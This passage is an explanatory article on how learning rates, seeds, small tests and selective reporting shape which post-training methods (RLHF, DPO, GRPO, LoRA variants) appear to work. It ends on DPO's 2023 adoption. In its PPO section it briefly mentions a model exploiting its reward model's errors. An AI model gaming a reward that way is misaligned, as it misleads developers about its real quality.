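# How tuning luck and hindsight shape which alignment techniques are adopted

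## What does it take to say that a post-training method works?

Post-training is the training a language model gets after its initial training on text, to make it helpful, safe or better at particular tasks. A post-training method can look useless at one learning rate (the number that scales how far each training step moves the model's weights) and excellent at another, and researchers may well judge the method before anyone has tried both.

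*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how the learning rate can determine which method looks better. The team trained Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, on mathematics problems using LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. The model scored 6.9% on the test problems at a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, 20.5% at 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, and zero at 6.3 × 10⁻³. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that picks different starting values for the extra matrices, beat plain LoRA by about four and a half points at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and lost to it by a little over four points at 1.1 × 10⁻³. Two careful groups that each tested only one of these rates could have published opposite conclusions. With the best rate for each method, PiSSA scored 20.7% and LoRA 20.5%, a tie given how much repeated runs varied. Of the 64 papers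 on LoRA variants that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 46 presented results under one fixed learning rate.

### From imitation to preferences

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model trains to imitate them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The drawback is that people often find it harder to write a good answer than to say which of two answers is better.

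Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI produced InstructGPT by applying RLHF in two stages after SFT. First, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model altered to output one number per answer, so that it gave the preferred answer the higher number. In the second stage, they had the SFT model write new answers, scored these with the reward model, and adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

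They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for that last adjustment. To determine whether a score is good for a given prompt, PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward to expect given the answer so far. PPO then makes tokens more likely if they lead to more reward than predicted and less likely if they lead to less, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the SFT model's probabilities, because a model trained too hard to raise its reward model scores ends up exploiting the reward model's errors.

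Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that RLHF already had, which is high reward minus β times the drift from a reference model. The ideal solution to that problem has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

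Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). In the usual statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z(x) is far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that ordinary training can minimize on a fixed file of comparisons:

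$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here s_θ(x, y) = log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), which measures how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of answer y relative to the reference model. The other symbols are these:

- x is a prompt, y_w the answer people preferred and y_l the one they liked less. 𝒟 is the dataset of such triples, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
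- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to answer y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training began (normally the SFT model).
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability.
- β sets how closely the model should stay to the reference.

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, because each pair's pull on the weights weakens sooner as training separates the two answers. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the pair still pulls on the weights with 93% of its initial strength. With β at 0.5, which they used for summarization, the figure is 67%. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Lambert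 points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the preferred answer can therefore become less likely during training, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) returns to reinforcement learning but drops PPO's value network, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced GRPO, describes a run in which the model wrote 64 answers to each question. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. That score applies to every token of the answer. Dropping the value network saves memory, but GRPO often needs far more samples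 per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### What goes into a comparison

Each of these algorithms has hyperparameters, which are settings that the experimenter chooses and training does not change. Examples include β, the learning rate, and the batch size (how many examples go into each step). *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its experiments were most sensitive to the peak learning rate and β.

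Hyperparameter values that work well in one project do not carry over easily to the next. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives a β of 5, fifty times the DPO default, but its version of the loss divides by the length of each answer, so the two values are not directly comparable. Its chosen learning rates for DPO range from 7 × 10⁻⁸ for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to 10⁻⁶ for a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

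A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used the seeds 42, 123 and 456 to control the shuffling of the training data, the order of the preference pairs and the starting weights of one layer. The standard deviation of scores across the seeds was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

A data mixture is the set of sources of training examples and their proportions. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues mixed 10% of ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning that prepared their models for PPO, because they found that it helped. A sweep is a set of runs that systematically tries many hyperparameter values. For SFT, the team swept seven learning rates on the two smaller models and five on the largest. The tuning budget is the number of runs or amount of compute used to find good settings, and here the largest model, whose runs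 needed the most compute, got the fewest runs.

An ablation removes or changes one component to find out how much it contributed. For example, "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compared PPO with and without extra updates on pretraining text. Labelers liked the two versions about equally, but scores on public language benchmarks fell more without the updates.

The baseline a new method has to beat, whether an existing method or the untrained starting model, needs tuning too. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. But two of the paper's authors also held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a prompt to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Against GPT-3 with a prefix like this, the figure was 71%, so two person-hours of work on the baseline lowered the result by 14 points.

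### Four things "it works" can mean

The weakest claim is that the method worked in one run, meaning that somebody trained a model and the score went up. Even a single run can be mistaken for several. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared several methods on Qwen models of different sizes, and DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under three different seeds. The scores were identical because Li's software had not been passing the seed to the component that orders the data, so it had repeated the same run three times. After Li fixed the bug and retrained with three seeds, the average was 49.08%, about two points lower, with a standard deviation of 0.61.

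A stronger claim is that the method works on average over seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, using the same three seeds for both. On a 7-billion-parameter model, VEPO scored higher with every seed, by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Each method's scores varied by only about 0.4 points from seed to seed, so a lucky data order is unlikely to explain the difference. However, repeating seeds does not correct for a badly chosen learning rate, because every repeat uses the same one.

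Most readers probably take a paper to be claiming that its method beats an equally tuned alternative. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), which studies optimizers for initial training rather than post-training, has a useful measure for this called "survival", the share of a method's gain that remains after both methods are tuned. It is the gap between the two methods after tuning, divided by the gap at their default settings. In Lee and colleagues' figures for PiSSA, survival is about 5% if the default is 2 × 10⁻⁵. It would be negative if the default were 1.1 × 10⁻³, because PiSSA was behind at that setting, so a survival figure is meaningful only when the default is stated.

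Methods can also get the same tuning budget without being equally well tuned. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* ran a small search for each method it reproduced, with only two learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. A method whose best rate lies well outside that range gains little from the search, even if the budgets are equal. *Tune the Baseline First* follows a stricter rule and extends the range whenever the estimated best value falls on its edge. Lee and colleagues likewise chose ranges wide enough to contain each method's peak. They add that many of the LoRA papers that did tune reported only the final best score, so readers can't check whether the search was wide enough.

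The most demanding claim is that the method keeps working on new models and data. In Li's results, the ranking of methods changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, was the worst of five methods that train on fixed data, scoring 38.7% on GSM8K against 54.4% for SFT. At 7 billion, it was the best of the same five, scoring 85.8% against 76.4% for SFT. The gap between methods also depended on the test. At the smaller size, the methods Li compared spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

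The reversal at 7 billion parameters may be due to the learning rate. Li used a rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method at every size, and trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA. In Lee and colleagues' Gemma runs, the best rate for LoRA was at least 200 times higher. SFT improved Li's largest model by only 0.6 points, which is roughly what too low a rate would produce. But LoRA and full training gave nearly the same SFT score at 3 billion parameters, so LoRA may not be the cause. Without a learning-rate sweep at the larger size, it is hard to tell whether the methods' merits changed or the fixed rate suited them differently. Testing a method at several model sizes doesn't guarantee a fair comparison at any of them.

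### Judgement, adoption, luck and hindsight

Researchers may believe the evidence shows that a method works without adopting it, and they sometimes adopt methods for reasons other than the evidence. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, lists several open models from 2025 whose developers used DPO, but also argues that most labs have the engineers to do other things with higher peak performance. On that view, DPO works, but the leading labs still have reason to use something else. Ouyang and colleagues started their reward model from a version of GPT-3 that had already trained on public language tasks, "mostly for historical reasons", although other starting points gave similar results.

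Hyperparameter luck is the part of a method's apparent merit or failure that comes from which settings and seeds people happened to try. Showing it requires two pieces of evidence. The first is a later sweep in which the original gap between methods shrinks, vanishes or changes sign when each method is run at its own best settings over several seeds. The second is a record of what the first users tried, because even a method that is very sensitive to its learning rate can be judged fairly if they searched widely. A gap that survives the sweep is evidence against luck, as is a failure that persists at every reasonable setting.

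Some effects of settings reflect real properties of a method rather than luck. Lee and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss at the start of training and found it about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, which fits PiSSA's need for a learning rate about ten times lower. Anyone who had taken that measurement could have predicted that using the same learning rate for both would be unfair. Working well across a wide range of settings is also a real merit, because a user who can do only one run may not find a method's best settings. Rafailov and colleagues claimed this kind of advantage when they reported that DPO did well with almost no tuning, and a comparison of tuned peaks would miss it.

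A hindsight narrative is an account, written once the outcome is known, that makes a method's success or failure look expected. Evidence for one comes from documents written before the outcome was known, such as papers, configuration files, forum posts and release notes. An account is more suspect if it leaves out failed runs that those documents record, or if its explanation would fit the opposite result equally well. For instance, Lambert's textbook chapter mentions a "brief delay" after DPO's release while people found the right data and "surprisingly low learning rates", although Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, had listed a default of 10⁻⁶. This mismatch is a reason to check the chapter's account, but an account written afterwards can still be true. If researchers gave the same explanation before the outcome was clear, it was a correct prediction.

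## How can tuning and chance make one method look better than another?

Suppose that two post-training methods are equally good, and that their scores vary from run to run following the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team runs the old method once and its new method 20 times with different seeds, then reports the best score of each. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method will score about 3.7 points higher on average. It has a 20 in 21 chance of scoring higher, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to get the top score and only one used the old method.

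| Number of runs | Average lead of the best run, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

The first few extra runs of the old method reduce the expected gap the most. If the team had run it three times, the expected gap would have fallen to about 2 points, and with 20 runs of each method it would have been zero.

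A search over hyperparameters works in the same way, except that part of the gain is usually real, because anyone who reuses the better settings also benefits from them. The part that came from a lucky seed disappears on a rerun with a different seed. Readers can't separate the two parts from a single best score without more runs.

### Unequal tuning budgets

A poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is, and some of the best measurements of this effect come from initial training rather than post-training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights), with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had claimed that newer optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but several of those papers had taken AdamW's settings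 from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing one number in that recipe, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Once Wen and colleagues had tuned every optimizer, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

Poor tuning can also hide a real gain. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that three newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when their settings were scaled correctly with model size. With the wrong scaling rule, the advantage quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues ran their full search only on models of up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings for the largest ones. The decline they saw may therefore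 be partly due to tuning, although they extrapolated AdamW's settings too.

### The expected best score after n tries

When one method really is better than another on average, the budget can still decide which one wins. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the best score they would expect after n tries, for every n up to the number they ran. If each try draws its settings at random, the formula is:

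$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\sum_{v} v\,\big[P(V\le v)^n-P(V<v)^n\big]$$

V is the score of one random try, and V\*ₙ is the best score in n tries. The sum runs over the scores v that the search produced, and P(V ≤ v) and P(V < v) are the shares of tries that scored at most v and below v. The best of n tries is at most v only if all n are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting P(V < v)ⁿ, the chance that all n fall below v, leaves the chance that the best is exactly v.

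Suppose three random tries of method A scored 64, 65 and 66, and three tries of method B scored 55, 62 and 72. With one try, A has the higher expected score, 65 against 63. With two tries, the formula gives an expected best score of 65.4 for A and 66.8 for B, and with three tries, 65.7 and 68.8. A is therefore the better choice for a team that can do only one run, and B for a team that can do several, so both teams could truthfully report that their choice did better.

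The paper found the same pattern in real searches. Logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a small neural network each got 50 random trials at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of fewer than about 10 trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. On a related task, the paper compared three ways of giving a classifier information about words. The simplest did best with under two hours of computing, a more elaborate one with its weights frozen did best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning those weights did best with ten days. An earlier paper had concluded that freezing beats fine-tuning, which is true only for the middle budget.

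The formula allows the same try to be drawn twice, so it tends to give too low a value when n is close to the number of tries made. In the example above, the best of B's three tries was 72, but the formula gives 68.8 for n = 3. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that the biased estimates led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models is better, because a less biased estimate can vary more. Either version requires the number of tries, which few papers reported. Among 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, *Show Your Work* found that 74% gave at least some of their best settings but only 10% gave the number of tries.

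### Seed noise

The 2-point standard deviation in the opening example is too high for some experiments and too low for others. *LODESTAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve how a question-answering system picks among candidate answers. Three runs that differed only in the order and grouping of the training questions had a standard deviation of 0.54 points. Repeating one run with the same seed moved the score by 0.10 points, so most of the variation came from the data order. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain the method's gain, because the gain was 1.9 points and the team used the middle run for its statistical tests.

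Larger effects are easier to separate from noise. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains models to carry out machine-learning projects, reports success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% for three seeds of its baseline. The new method, SPICE, scored 20.8 points higher on average on tasks like those in training and 5.0 points higher on less familiar ones. All three SPICE runs beat all three baseline runs on both sets of tasks. This alone is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in 20 on a given set of tasks if the methods were equal. The size of the gap relative to the noise is much more convincing.

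*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, calls a 2-point accuracy gain from a single seed indefensible. It accepts a single seed for measurements such as training speed, where repeated batches within the run show how much the measurement varies.

### Small tests, and choosing on the test

Even with the weights fixed, a score depends on which questions the test happens to contain. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

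$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. At 50% accuracy, the error is 9.1 points on a test of 30 questions. It is 1.4 points on a test of 1,319, the size of GSM8K's. A comparison involves two such errors. If two models answer separate sets of 30 questions, the standard error of the difference is 12.9 points, and one model has to lead by about 25 points before the usual 95% interval excludes a tie.

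Giving both models the same questions reduces the error, since questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls back to 9.1 points. Asking each question many times and averaging the scores also helps, but only to a point. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance. The 30-question test would still have an error of about 5 points, because repetition doesn't increase the number of different questions.

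Small tests also make differences between seeds look larger. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three systems that answer questions by searching for information, using five seeds for each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125.

This becomes a bigger problem when a team uses the test to choose its settings. Suppose 20 trained models each have a 50% chance of getting any question right. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 67% on a 30-question test and about 53% on one with 1,319 questions. Models trained from the same starting point share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A team can avoid this bias by choosing a model on separate validation questions and then testing it once. MLToolBench instead evaluated the final version of every run and did not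 pick a seed or a stopping point by its test score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of selection in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on visitors' votes between answers from two anonymous models. The site let some companies test several private variants and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and Google had 10, while the paper found none from academic labs. The paper proves that the expected top score among several variants is higher than the expected score of a single entry, as long as measured scores vary at all. In its simulation, a weaker family of models with several private entries outranked a stronger family that submitted one. Real variants differ in quality, so some of a company's gain from choosing among them is genuine, but the ranking does not show how much.

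### Many teams, one published winner

Selection can happen even when each team runs only one experiment. Suppose 20 teams each test a different idea by comparing one run of it with one run of the baseline, and none of the ideas has any effect. With the same 2-point standard deviation, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The luckiest of the 20 teams will see a gain of about 5.3 points on average. If that team publishes and the other 19 move on, readers see one large gain and no failures.

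Significance tests don't solve this. If a useless idea has a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless ideas will pass. Every team may have behaved honestly, and the winning paper could include its full configuration files without any sign of the other 19 attempts. Publication is therefore the hardest of these mechanisms to document in any particular case. Its clearest symptom is that gains shrink when other groups repeat the experiment, but a weak baseline also causes this.

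### Why identical settings are not a fair comparison

Running every method with the same settings, which researchers often do to be fair, can give one method an advantage. This happens when PiSSA and LoRA share a learning rate, and it happens with other methods and settings too. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so the choice of a shared value would partly determine which one looked better.

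The same nominal learning rate can mean different things for different methods. LoRA+, a variant of LoRA, trains one of the two extra matrices at a rate 16 times higher than the other's, so part of it learns 16 times faster than in LoRA at the same nominal rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested many variants across a range of rates on a set of language-understanding tasks. Plain LoRA averaged 55.2 at the lowest rate and 79.7 at 10⁻⁴. All the variants that change only the starting values did better than LoRA at small rates such as 10⁻⁵, so a comparison at those rates would have favoured them. When each method used its best rate, only one variant of any kind, RaSA, clearly beat LoRA, with a score of 81.4.

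Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tuned ten methods separately on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The methods' peak scores were within 0.84 points of each other, although two of the variants needed learning rates about 18 times lower than LoRA's. LoRA's best learning rate also depended on batch size, rising on Gemma-3-1B from 2 × 10⁻⁴ with a batch size of 16 to 1.1 × 10⁻³ with a batch size of 128. A team that copies a learning rate from an earlier paper but uses a larger batch may therefore be undertraining its baseline. These experiments do not rule out that some variants are better. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose developers swept the learning rate and still reported a gain of about 2%.

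Giving every method the same number of trials is better, but it can still be unfair. *Show Your Work* points out that methods have different search ranges, and that years of experience may have narrowed the range for a familiar method before the counted trials begin. One method's trials can also take far more compute than another's.

Methods with more hyperparameters get a further advantage. In *Position: Ignoring Hyperparameter Tuning Costs Misleads the Development of Efficient RL Algorithms*, Tang and Zhang compared three reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated robots, trying three values for each hyperparameter. GRPO had two hyperparameters, giving nine combinations, while basic PPO had 27 combinations and PPO with an extra refinement had 81. When they compared each algorithm at its best combination, the refined PPO came first and GRPO last. They then counted the whole search by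 multiplying the training each algorithm needed by its number of combinations, which moved basic PPO into first place. GRPO still came last despite having the fewest combinations, and it failed to reach the target score on two of the five tasks.

Counting all of the tuning against a method probably overstates the effort for a user who can start from published settings. Tuning effort still matters when comparing methods for language models, though, and the same number of trials can take very different amounts of compute. Each PPO or GRPO run has to generate its own answers, while every run in a DPO sweep can reuse the same file of comparisons.

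Adkins, Bowling and White, in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a method relies on tuning. They took its average score with settings tuned for each task and subtracted its average score with the best single setting for all tasks. Across 4.3 million runs, the modifications to PPO that raised its tuned score also increased this difference. A user who relies on one default may not get the benefit that those modifications give a user who tunes for each task.

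### Hyperparameter deception

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that the choice of which settings to tune can change which method looks better. They repeated a well-known comparison of two optimizers, SGD and Adam, on an image-recognition task. When they searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD did better. When they also searched over ε, a constant in Adam's update rule, the two were essentially equal. Each search gave a clear result with tight error bars, and a significance test on either one would not have revealed the problem because it measures only the variation within that search.

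They call this hyperparameter deception, and it needs no dishonest researcher. To define it, they imagine a demon that may choose any search ranges and seeds, run experiments up to a time limit t, and throw away any results it dislikes. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe from deception if, for every claim p,

$$\neg\big(\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}p\;\wedge\;\Diamond_t\,\mathcal{B}\neg p\big)$$

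Here ◇ₜ means that the demon can bring something about within time t, and ℬp means that the observer concludes p. If the demon can lead the observer to conclude p, it must not be able to lead the same observer to conclude "not p". An observer meets this condition if they accept p only when the evidence supports it and no search within time t could have supported "not p". If the demon could lead this observer to either conclusion, a search supporting "not p" would have to be both possible and impossible within that time.

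Nobody can check every possible search, so Cooper and colleagues tested an approximation. They ran 200 random trials for each optimizer, drew 10,000 small samples from those trials, and checked whether each sample supported the claim that SGD beats Adam. About 79% did not. An observer who requires 75% agreement would conclude that SGD is not better, and one who requires 80% would draw no conclusion. The approach guards against contradictory conclusions, but the conclusions it produces can still be wrong.

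The example also shows how much the result depends on which range of settings counts as reasonable. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients plus ε, which is normally tiny. In the voting experiment, ε ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹². With values that large, the gradient measure hardly affects the division, so Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum and the two unsurprisingly perform alike. One could fairly object that this is no longer a test of Adam. No statistical procedure can settle that objection, because it is about what counts as Adam.

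Hyperparameter deception is also a claim about what could happen. Even if different ranges would have reversed a published result, the researchers' choice may have been reasonable.

### Three seeds and five conclusions

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe these problems in their own work. They were using LoRA to teach open models to reason in Greek, but accuracy on their Greek tests did not improve. For several weeks they treated this as a problem with the training data and built five more datasets. They compared ways of selecting data, versions of the dataset and training schedules, and interpreted the differences. Then they retrained one recipe on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data. The 1,000 test questions stayed the same.

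| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Score on logic questions | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores ranged over 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The two researchers had been explaining differences between recipes that were all smaller than that range, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. One was that careful data selection helped. Using their 15,607 best-rated examples gave a score of 69.5, and using the same number chosen at random gave 69.0. They calculated that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest single difference, 6.3 points, with 90% reliability, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2 points.

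Three runs are too few to measure the noise well. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores also look more like two ordinary runs and one failure than like a bell curve. If one run in three does fail like this, a team that tries the recipe once has a 1-in-3 chance of seeing it fail, and might then drop it. A team that reports the best of three runs has only a 1-in-27 chance that all three fail, so it might recommend the same recipe.

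One accuracy result held up better. Across 15 separately trained Qwen models, recipes that used only examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6, against 66.7 for recipes that added a second phase with ordinary conversations. In a permutation test, randomly regrouping the models produced a gap this large with a probability of 0.0008. But the dataset version also varied among these models. When the researchers compared only models trained on the same version, few comparisons remained and the probability rose to 0.125.

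Some measures of behaviour were far more stable than accuracy. With all three seeds the model reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The length figures are better evidence of stability, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge, because the Greek share could hardly vary once it had reached its maximum. The change from the original models was also large enough to see in a single run. Given Greek questions, the original models reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases, while the released fine-tuned models did so about 98% of the time.

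However, whether a model ends with the requested answer line is also a behaviour, and the failure rate ranged from 3% to 41% across the same seeds. Measures closer to alignment are not always stable either. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models along five post-training paths, with three seeds each, and measured how far their answers agreed with a political party's positions. The typical variation between seeds was more than six times as large for the least stable combination of model and path as for the most stable one. DPO generally reduced this variation, but whether the reduction lasted through later GRPO training depended on the model and the measure.

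## Did DPO have to wait for the right learning rate?

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO on 29 May 2023, but more than four months passed before a model trained with it attracted much attention. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains widely used training software, released that model, Zephyr, in October. In November the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organization, released Tülu 2 and showed that DPO also worked on a model with 70 billion parameters.

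The documents from 2023 only partly fit the popular explanation for the delay, which is that DPO needed a much lower learning rate than people were used to. In the Stanford lecture *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) credited Zephyr with discovering "weird low learning rates that are now standard". If that explanation is right, DPO is a clear case of hyperparameter luck.

### From the paper to 70 billion parameters

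Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO only on models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger models to future work. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. An earlier Google method, SLiC-HF, also trained models on preference pairs without reinforcement learning.

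Nathan Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, gave a detailed account of the next few months in *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects. He described a debate that had run since June. DPO's loss took only four to six extra lines of code, so people kept asking when somebody would use it for a notable large model. Some of the doubts were unrelated to tuning. Critics argued that a method without a separate reward model would be weak in general use, and many experts told Lambert that the mathematics conflicted with the realities of RLHF at scale. He had not heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, and he knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it.

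In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best base model of its size. They first trained it to imitate about 200,000 filtered conversations that GPT-3.5 had generated. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. They paired the top-rated answer to each prompt with a random one of the other three, and trained for three epochs (passes through the data) at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and which Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86.

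The Tülu 2 team applied Zephyr's DPO settings to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The run took several weeks and succeeded on the first attempt. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that this had never happened to him before. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch, 4 more in the second and only slightly in the third. Lambert thought a lower learning rate explained a large part of DPO's progress. He wrote that Zephyr's rate was low enough to confuse many practitioners, whose usual default was 3 × 10⁻⁴.

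### Half the published rate

Zephyr's learning rate was 600 times lower than that default, but only two times lower than the one in the DPO paper.

| Setting | DPO paper, May 2023 | Zephyr, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 |
| β | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) | 0.1 |
| Warm-up | 150 steps | first 10% of steps |
| Largest model | 6 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
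| Source of the preferences | People, or a classifier for film reviews | GPT-4 |

Adjusting for batch size brings the two recipes even closer. Smaller batches usually need lower learning rates, as Lee and colleagues found with LoRA. One common rule of thumb scales the rate in proportion to the batch size, which makes the two settings equivalent. Another rule, often used with Adam-type optimizers, scales the rate with the square root of the batch size, which leaves Zephyr's rate lower by a factor of 1.4.

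It is also unclear whether the Zephyr team discovered the rate themselves. Tunstall and colleagues reported results for different numbers of epochs but no sweep over learning rates. In their acknowledgements, they thanked three of DPO's inventors for sharing insights, so the rate may have come from the inventors' own practice.

It is harder to establish what other people tried over the summer. Two configuration files from July 2023, for DPO runs on Pythia models with Anthropic's dialogue data, set the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ and use the paper's 150 warm-up steps. Some early users therefore followed the published setting, but two files aren't enough to tell how many. Others may have started with 3 × 10⁻⁴ or with PPO settings, since Interconnects reports that people had mostly been trying to adapt PPO recipes to DPO. A rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would not have looked strange to anyone using LoRA, for which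 Lee and colleagues found that rates of about that size worked best.

If many users did start that high, they overlooked a suitable value that was already published. The paper may have encouraged this by saying that DPO needed virtually no tuning and giving the learning rate only in an appendix, which left readers little reason to think that the exact number mattered. This would still count as an accident of tuning, but correcting it required no new discovery.

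Practitioners have not settled on Zephyr's learning rate since then. TRL, the Hugging Face library that the Zephyr team used, now defaults to 10⁻⁶ for DPO, as in the original paper. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lets customers choose DPO learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is Zephyr's rate, up to 10⁻⁴.

### What else changed in October 2023

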